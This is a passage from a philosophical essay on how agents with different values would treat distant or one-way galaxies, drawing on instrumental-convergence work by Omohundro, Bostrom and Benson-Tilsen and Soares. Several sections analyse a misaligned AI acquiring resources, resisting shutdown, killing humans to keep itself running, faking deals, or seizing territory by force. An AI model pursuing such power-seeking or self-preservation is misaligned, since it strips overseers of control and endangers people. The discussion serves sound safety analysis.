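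Price supports this with a case in which a shark bites off his leg. A clinic offers to replace it, but he learns that the surgeons will copy his whole body and take the leg from the copy, who will wake up legless in another ward. He finds this disturbing, even after hearing that the other ward is in a branch of very low weight. In ordinary life we can ignore a very unlikely victim because we are confident that he won't exist. The legless man certainly will exist, so we need some other reason to give him less weight.

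Greaves answers that all the people affected by branching are the agent itself, unlike the separate people in a problem about fair shares. Price replies by supposing that he is deciding how to benefit a group of children, cares only about their total happiness, and then learns that he will be reincarnated as one of them. He may decide to favour that child, but rationality doesn't require it, because his decision depends on what matters to him now. The same applies to the colony. A person at home might come to care about it if she learned that she would one day be reborn there, but she could also care about it without learning that.

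Price's argument is stronger against a requirement to use Born weights than against indifference. If reason doesn't dictate preferences, it also permits someone to ignore the legless man completely. But Price's point about existence counts against a common excuse for indifference. People may feel that a galaxy beyond the horizon matters less because it seems less real to them, and may confuse seeming less real with being less likely to exist. If they are confident that it exists and that people suffer there, they can't justify a low weight by appealing to a low probability.

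### Does fact become a matter of taste?

Critics usually object that treating probabilities as degrees of concern makes facts a matter of taste. In the discussion of *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, one commenter asked whether an atheist and a creationist would then differ only in their tastes. He also asked why anyone should care about worlds with simple laws rather than possible worlds where everything turns out as he would like. If he can choose how much to care about each world, he could care only about those and stop worrying.

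The reply was that the commenter does not care only about the convenient worlds. An agent's values don't change just because different ones would be easier to satisfy, and someone who cares about people in inconvenient worlds has a reason to plan for them. As a test, he was asked whether he would put all his money into lottery tickets if a watertight argument convinced him that all possible worlds were real. If not, he may already care more about simple worlds. He answered that he also remembered that wishing for things had not made them happen. But other possible worlds contain people with the same memories whose next wish comes true, so his memories help only if he already gives those worlds little weight.

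Matolcsi takes the objection seriously in *Probabilities are not the right concept*. If somebody says there is a 50 per cent chance that Bigfoot is in the next room, he doesn't want to treat the claim like a preference for vanilla ice cream. He would like to define probability by what people would bet, but bets also depend on what the prize is worth. Someone who thought hyperinflation was likely might still not bet on it to win $10, because the money would be worth so little if it happened. So he considers a prize that events on Earth could not affect, a happy new planet very far away. If he is indifferent between getting the planet if there is hyperinflation and getting it with a 10 per cent chance from a random number generator, his probability of hyperinflation is 10 per cent.

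This test works only for people who care about distant places. An agent that gives the planet no weight will be indifferent between all such bets, so we can't infer its beliefs from its choices. It may still have beliefs, and we could test for them by offering prizes at home instead. Matolcsi also sees problems for people who do care. If they are betting on how many alien civilisations exist, another happy planet may be worth less to them in an already crowded universe. If they are betting on whether they live in a simulation, it is unclear whether the planet would appear inside or outside it. He concludes that probabilities are useful for ordinary questions but the wrong tool for weighing possible worlds against one another.

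The objection is strongest for events in a single universe. If two people at home disagree about whether the colony ship arrived, one of them is wrong, and the passengers could say which. We wouldn't describe this as a difference in how much they care. Treating probabilities as degrees of concern is more plausible for the weights an agent gives whole universes before it has any evidence, because the agent can't check those weights against anything. Even there, the view is awkward if it denies that there are facts about which worlds exist, because people in a universe we give no weight would have as much reason as we do to think they exist, and our lack of concern would not make them wrong.

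## What would an agent indifferent to empty or unobserved space do if it could expand there?

An agent that places no value on a lifeless galaxy may still take it apart. Losing the stars doesn't matter to the agent, so it will take their fuel whenever it values the fuel more than the resources needed to get it. People often ignore things they don't care about, but usually because they have no use for them. For example, a landowner who doesn't care about a bare hillside leaves it alone until someone finds copper there.

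### Stripping a region that doesn't matter

An agent that doesn't care what happens in a region may still take resources from it to use elsewhere. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) proves this for a simple model. The model's universe consists of separate regions, and the agent's utility is the sum of the values it gives to their final states. Acting in a region can use up or produce resources, and the agent can spend what it gains in any region. It is indifferent to a region if it gives every possible state of that region the same value. If the agent can get more resources out of such a region than it has to put in, and the gain would let it do better elsewhere than it could without that region, then every optimal plan takes resources from the region.

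A toy universe made of bits, each of which is 0, 1 or burnt out, illustrates the result. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1 to get a unit of energy, and it can use a unit to change a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose home contains 0000 and a dead galaxy contains 1010. If the agent uses only home, it has to burn two bits to change the other two, which gives it 2 points. But it doesn't value the galaxy's 1s, so it can burn all four bits there, change all four bits at home and get 4 points.

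Valuing the galaxy a little doesn't protect it. If each 1 there is worth 0.1 points, the agent still does best by burning everything, because sparing the two 1s would leave it with 3.2 points instead of 4. If each is worth 2 points, the agent keeps the 1s but also burns bits at home to turn the galaxy's 0s into 1s. It would leave the galaxy as it is only if its utility function rewarded doing so by more than it could gain from interfering, and the tiny value Moore gives unseen beauty would rarely be enough.

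Benson-Tilsen and Soares dispute some writers' claim that powerful agents would leave us alone because resources are so abundant. They argue that a region is safe only if stripping it takes more resources than it yields. Plentiful energy elsewhere isn't enough to save it, because an agent that has already stripped a thousand galaxies may still have a use for one more. Their proof assumes an agent that always finds the best plan, so it doesn't establish when an agent with limited abilities would start behaving this way.

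### Why so many goals favour expansion

The idea behind this model came from Steve Omohundro, who argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that sufficiently advanced artificial agents of any design will tend to acquire resources unless something explicitly counteracts the tendency. His example is a robot that only wants to win chess games against good players. More computing power would help it win, and so would money for books and tutors. As Omohundro pointed out in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), most resources are in space, so such a robot has a reason to explore it. It also has a reason to arrive first, because it can then use the resources for longer and keep rivals from taking them.

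*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that an agent that cares only about a small volume of space, such as its home planet, could still use distant matter. It could build computers that work out better ways of running the planet, or strengthen the planet's defences. Each addition might help less than the last. But if the agent can build a probe that copies itself from local materials, it needs to launch only one, so even small benefits could justify continuing to expand. The paper makes the same point about an agent that only wants to make 32 paperclips, which could keep using resources to check them because it can never be quite certain that it made them correctly.

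An agent's impatience determines whether a typical probe is worth sending, but doesn't by itself set a date for the last one. Suppose the agent halves the value of everything for each century of delay. Each probe uses 1 unit of resources at launch and brings in 3 units a century later, which are worth 1.5 at launch. A launch ten centuries from now matters only about a thousandth as much to the agent today, but the value of what the probe uses and the value of what it brings in shrink equally, so launching is still worthwhile. If each probe brought in only 1.5 units, they would be worth 0.75 at launch, and the agent would never start.

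Bostrom allows for other limits. Expansion may take too many resources for an agent that can't build probes efficiently, and an agent that starts late may find that others have already taken everything within reach. He adds that the possibility of powerful rivals complicates the reasoning in ways we don't fully understand.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow doubts that the tendency to acquire resources is as general as Omohundro and Bostrom suggest. Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* uses decision theory to examine agents with random desires, and concludes that we shouldn't give better than even odds that such an agent will choose to acquire resources. One reply is that Gallow's models leave out actions that, like acquiring resources, put an agent in a better position to pursue its goals later. The dispute matters most when we know nothing about an agent's goals. If we know that an agent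 wants more paperclips, we can predict that it will want metal without relying on a claim about random desires.

### Where the motive runs out

An agent that values only home has a reason to stop expanding long before the acceleration of the universe puts everything else out of reach, which is when Bostrom expected an expanding agent to stop. Some galaxies are close enough for the agent to reach but too far away for it to send materials or the results of calculations back home. The agent therefore has a motive to expand into at most about one eighth of the volume it could reach, and into less if its cargo travels well below the speed of light.

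Defence gives the agent no reason to go farther. Suppose rivals live 12 billion light years away. A fleet they launched today at nearly the speed of light could still reach the agent's home. But by the time a ship sent from home arrived to stop them, any fleet that could threaten home would already have left. The agent would do better to intercept the attackers on their way, in space from which they could still reach home.

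Uncertainty about cosmology could give the agent a reason to send probes even to galaxies from which cargo could never return if cosmic expansion keeps accelerating. Suppose launching a probe uses resources worth 1 point, and the cargo would be worth 2,000 points if it arrived. If the agent thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the acceleration will end in time for the cargo to get back, the probe has an expected return of 2 points, so the agent launches it. The fewer resources a probe uses, the smaller the chance needed to justify launching it.

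The agent might also fill one-way galaxies by neglect. A self-copying probe will keep spreading unless its builders program it to stop. A stopping rule takes some effort to design and test, and a faulty one might halt the probe while it was still useful. An agent that gives no weight to one-way galaxies has no reason to accept even a little effort or risk to keep its machines out of them.

### Five agents and one dead galaxy

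The table compares five agents that can each send a probe to the same lifeless galaxy. In the second column, cargo and messages can return from the galaxy. In the third, the galaxy is a one-way region, so they can't. The table assumes that probes take few resources, that there are no rivals, and that the universe's expansion is certain to keep accelerating.

| What the agent values | Galaxy within return range | One-way galaxy |
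|---|---|---|
| Welfare anywhere | Settles it if the settlers' lives would be good | Settles it on the same condition |
| Only events at home | Mines it for fuel and defences | Ignores it |
| Only its own observations | Mines it to stay alive and keep its observations going | Ignores it, unless it moves there |
| Paperclips anywhere | Turns it into paperclips | Turns it into paperclips |
| Untouched nature | Protects it | Protects it |

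The agent that values welfare and the one that values paperclips would treat the two galaxies almost alike, because neither needs what it makes there to be brought back. They would prepare more carefully for the one-way galaxy, though, because they would never hear about a fault there. If a probe within return range reports that it is making defective paperclips, its builders can send a correction and see whether it worked.

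The agent that values only its own observations doesn't need distant galaxies to provide them, since it can feed itself false signals at home. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of a chess robot that can raise its internal count of wins without playing. But a robot that wants the highest possible count still needs energy and protection to keep counting, so it may mine a nearby galaxy for much the same reasons as an agent that values home. If the one-way galaxy offered a much longer supply of energy, the robot could move there and go on counting, without caring what happened at home after it left, while an agent that valued home would have no reason to go.

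The last agent's behavior depends on how it values untouched nature. If it follows a rule against disturbing other worlds itself, it stays at home, even if somebody else is about to strip the galaxy. If it instead wants as much of the universe as possible to stay untouched, it has a reason to keep settlers out, and its guards would need ships and fuel. It would strip one galaxy if that could supply the guards for a thousand others. In a one-way region, it would also have to trust its guards completely, because it could never find out whether they had become settlers themselves.

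### Suffering that the probes create

The galaxy stops being empty once something with experiences arrives or develops there. Suppose one kind of mining machine takes 100 units of resources to build and learns through a process that makes it suffer, while another takes 101 units and works equally well without suffering. An agent that values only home chooses the first machine to save 1 unit. So does the paperclip agent, which cares what happens in the galaxy but not how anyone there feels. Both agents would cause suffering without wanting to, because neither would give up any resources to prevent it.

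An agent that is indifferent only to places without observers would spend the extra unit if it recognised the machines as observers. It would never see the machines at work in a one-way galaxy, so it would have to decide before launch whether they count as observers.

These possibilities concern people who favour expansion as well as those who oppose it. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to a pessimistic argument by Phil Torres, rejects most of his claims but accepts that the risk of large-scale suffering belongs in any strategic discussion of humanity's future in space.

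### A universe in two sealed halves

A thought experiment from discussions of AI safety concerns whether a dangerous artificial agent would matter if it could never reach us. The universe has two halves. We live in the left half and choose the utility function of a powerful artificial agent in the right half. After that, neither half can affect the other. Both we and the agent have additive utility functions.

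Suppose we make a mistake, and the agent wants something worthless to us. In a shared universe, it might try to kill us to avoid being switched off or to use our resources. In the divided universe, it has no such motive if it follows causal decision theory, because our half cancels out when it compares its options. It still has reasons to protect itself, improve its technology and gather resources, but only on its own side. The risk that it will seek power over us therefore depends on where we are as well as what it wants.

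The mistake still wastes the right half. The agent may fill it with paperclips where there could have been happy people. We would never see this, but we could still prefer that it didn't happen.

One objection is that the division lowers the stakes only if we don't care about the right half. Anyone can make a mistake seem less serious by caring less about its results, so on this view, sealing the agent away just gives that half a low weight in the utility function without saying so. The reply is that the division also protects us, because an agent in the right half can't kill us, unlike one in our half.

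To separate the two points, suppose each half could be worth 100, we multiply the value of the right half by a weight w, and the misaligned agent reduces the value of everything it can reach to zero.

| Weight on the right half | Loss if the agent can reach both halves | Loss if it is sealed in the right half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 110 | 10 |
| 0 | 100 | 0 |

The reply is correct because sealing the agent away saves 100 points in every row. The objection is also correct about the last column, where the loss shrinks only because we care less. Someone who gives both halves equal weight still loses half of everything, so the sealed half isn't a safe place for them to make mistakes.

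The loss could also be greater than the table shows. If the agent fills its half with suffering worth −1,000 points, someone who gives that half full weight loses 1,100. Another part of the reply to the objection is that most mistakes would leave the half worthless rather than terrible, because we would have to be quite good at specifying goals to make an agent want to create humans and harm them. That seems right about deliberate cruelty, but it is less reassuring about suffering that the agent's machines undergo as a by-product, which doesn't require the agent to have any goal concerning humans. An agent that rejected causal decision theory might also commit to making its half terrible for us unless our half served its goals.

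Once a ship is far enough away, a one-way galaxy is like the right half, because nothing that happens there can hurt anyone at home. A person who values only home could therefore send a poorly tested artificial agent there without much worry, as long as it couldn't turn back on the way. Someone who cares about the galaxy might want to test the agent more thoroughly than an agent that stays at home, because nobody could correct it later.

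### Empty galaxies as wasted lives

If an empty galaxy could hold happy people, leaving it empty has a cost for anyone who values those people's lives. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated the cost for the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes our own:

1. The supercluster contains roughly 10¹³ stars.
2. An advanced civilisation could use each star to power about 10⁴² computer operations per second.
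3. Simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷ operations per second, so the supercluster could support 10¹³ × 10⁴² / 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ minds at once.
4. If each life lasts a century, every century of delay loses about 10³⁸ lives, or about 10²⁹ per second.

These figures assume that computers can have experiences. Bostrom also estimated that if 10 billion people with biological bodies could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ of them. Each second of delay would then lose more than 10 trillion potential lives. He was confident only that the numbers are huge.

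Bostrom argued that, for a total utilitarian, safety matters far more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years and a disaster could prevent us from ever settling any of them. He calculated that reducing the risk of such a disaster by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Ord's figures support the same conclusion. The expansion of space puts about three galaxies a year out of reach, so it would take about 67 million years to lose 200 million galaxies, or one per cent of the 20 billion now within reach. This estimate leaves out the stars that would burn out in the meantime.

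Bostrom's argument depends on his assumption that the extra lives would be worth living, which he considers modest because people commonly think that most present lives are. He also assumes that a life doesn't count for less when many other happy people exist or when it comes later. He allows the last two conditions to be relaxed somewhat. For example, someone who also values variety can accept the conclusion if a large enough part of what she values still adds up across lives.

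Other agents would value the same empty galaxies very differently. The paperclip agent can repeat Bostrom's calculation with paperclips instead of lives. An agent that values only its home loses the supplies it could have brought back during a delay, but loses nothing from galaxies too far away to bring anything back from. If the settlers' lives would be worse than no life, a total utilitarian should welcome any delay in settlement.

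Bostrom also considers people who care only about those who exist now or will exist anyway. For them, extinction is bad mainly because it shortens lives, and lives that never begin are no loss. If nobody alive today will survive to enjoy distant resources, preventing extinction is very important to them but doesn't outweigh everything else. If some of us might live that long, they have a reason to want rapid progress, because people who die of old age before space settlement will miss its benefits. They would then have to balance speed against safety, whereas Bostrom's total utilitarian should always choose safety.

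### Leaving seven eighths alone

Rather than settle everything, we could keep most of what we can reach as wilderness. Elvis and Milligan (2019), in *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?*, proposed that humanity should use at most one eighth of the exploitable material in the Solar System for as long as its economy keeps growing exponentially. The limit applies to the total, so people could use more of one asteroid and less of another. It excludes the material of the Sun. (The match with the one eighth of reachable space from which messages can return is a coincidence.)

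If resource use grows by 3.5 per cent a year, it doubles about every 20 years. By one estimate, a space economy growing at this rate would be using one eighth of the Solar System's resources after 400 years and all of them 60 years later. People are poor at judging exponential growth, so they might not notice the danger until the last few doublings. A limit of one eighth is meant to give them time to stop. An earlier limit, such as one sixteenth or one thirty-second, would give them more time, but small errors in the estimated growth rate would make it much harder to predict when they would reach it.

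The limit would not cause hardship soon. Elvis and Milligan calculate that one eighth of the iron in the asteroid belt is more than a million times Earth's estimated iron ore reserves.

The limit protects future humans, who would suffer if their industries ran out of material, so the argument for it doesn't require empty places to have value in themselves. Elvis and Milligan also say we might reasonably drop the limit if the economy reached a stable state or if we had a reliable way to stop growth.

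The proposal therefore conflicts with Bostrom's argument less than it first seems to. A total utilitarian who left seven eighths of one planetary system untouched would give up no more than about one part in 10¹³ of the supercluster, though the loss would be much greater if every system followed the same rule. An economy that kept growing at 3.5 per cent a year would get only 60 more years of growth from the extra material. But a stable civilisation might use it to support up to eight times as many people for billions of years, if material limited its population. Total utilitarians should want to use the rest once growth is under control, and the principle allows that.

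Other defenders of wilderness do claim that dead worlds have value in themselves. *Is the Solar System a Wilderness or a Construction Site?* (Likavčan 2025) discusses several of them. Charles Cockell and Gerda Horneck have proposed planetary parks, partly for scientific reasons and partly because extraterrestrial environments may have intrinsic value. Woodruff Sullivan wants a rule against causing physical or biological harm to any planetary body, because he sees each one as a unique project of nature that human interference could only spoil. Michael Mautner instead gives special status to life, because it is complex and fragile and tends to perpetuate itself. A view like Mautner's might give an agent a reason to bring life to a dead galaxy, which Sullivan's rule would forbid.

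Sullivan's reasons don't all apply to a one-way galaxy. His instrumental concern is that altering Mars would destroy evidence scientists could have studied, and he says we learn more by watching nature's experiments than by doing our own. Scientists at home could never study what happened in a one-way galaxy after a ship reached it, so they would lose no later evidence if settlers rebuilt it. Only the claim about intrinsic value gives those scientists a reason to leave it alone.

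Likavčan rejects the comparison with wilderness. He describes the Solar System as a construction site that includes the Earth and its life, and argues that conservation is one way of taking part in the construction. This may be a sensible guide for space agencies, and Likavčan thinks it places a greater burden on people to act with foresight. But an agent can't work out which changes to prefer from the fact that matter is always changing. An agent that wants a galaxy to develop without interference can accept that the galaxy is changing and still object to anyone building there.

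### A bargain over distant galaxies

Agents that value different places can sometimes divide the universe so that both get nearly everything they want. Suppose a home agent and a galaxy agent each control half of the home galaxy and 500 of the 1,000 distant galaxies within reach. The home agent gets 100 points for controlling the whole home galaxy and proportionally less for part of it. Its 500 distant galaxies add only 2 points, through better computing and defence. The galaxy agent gets 1 point for every galaxy it can use, wherever that galaxy is.

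| | Home agent | Galaxy agent |
|---|---|---|
| Each keeps its half | 50 + 2 = 52 | 0.5 + 500 = 500.5 |
| Home for one, distant galaxies for the other | 100 | 1,000 |

Each agent nearly doubles its score by trading. They could agree on many different terms, because the galaxy agent would give up its half of home for anything more than half a distant galaxy, and the home agent would give up all 500 of its distant galaxies for a further 3 per cent of home. Both gain because home is worth far more to one agent than to the other. If both valued galaxies linearly and wanted different products, they would gain nothing by swapping identical galaxies.

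Force can also end the bargain. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, agents trade only as long as they get more by trading than by taking what they want. Suppose that if the galaxy agent attacks, it either wins all 1,001 galaxies or loses everything. Without the bargain it has 500.5 galaxies, so attacking is worthwhile if its chance of winning is above 50 per cent. With the bargain it has 1,000, so its chance would have to be above about 99.9 per cent. The bargain therefore gives even an agent that would probably win a reason not to attack.

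But the trade may make the galaxy agent much stronger. If 500 more galaxies raise its chance of winning from 60 to 99.95 per cent, it will accept the bargain and then seize home as well. Bostrom suggests that agents could enforce deals if they could change their own goals in a way others could check. The galaxy agent could come to value keeping its promise for its own sake, and let the home agent inspect the change. If this isn't possible, the home agent should give away one-way galaxies first. Once the galaxy agent's ships have reached them, nothing they build there can be used against home.

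One-way galaxies cause a different problem if the galaxy agent has to rely on the home agent to settle them. Suppose only the home agent can build ships, and it promises to send them in return for the rest of the home galaxy. It could save money by launching empty hulls, and the galaxy agent would never get a report of the fraud. The galaxy agent would have to inspect the ships before they left, or check that the home agent had come to value keeping its word.

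A trade that suits both parties can still be bad for others. Suppose a third agent cares only about preventing suffering, and the galaxy agent's machines produce 1 point of suffering in every distant galaxy it uses. The trade raises the total from 500 points to 1,000. The home agent doesn't mind, because none of the suffering happens at home. To keep the other 500 galaxies out of the trade, the third agent would have to offer the home agent something worth more at home than the half of the galaxy it would otherwise receive.
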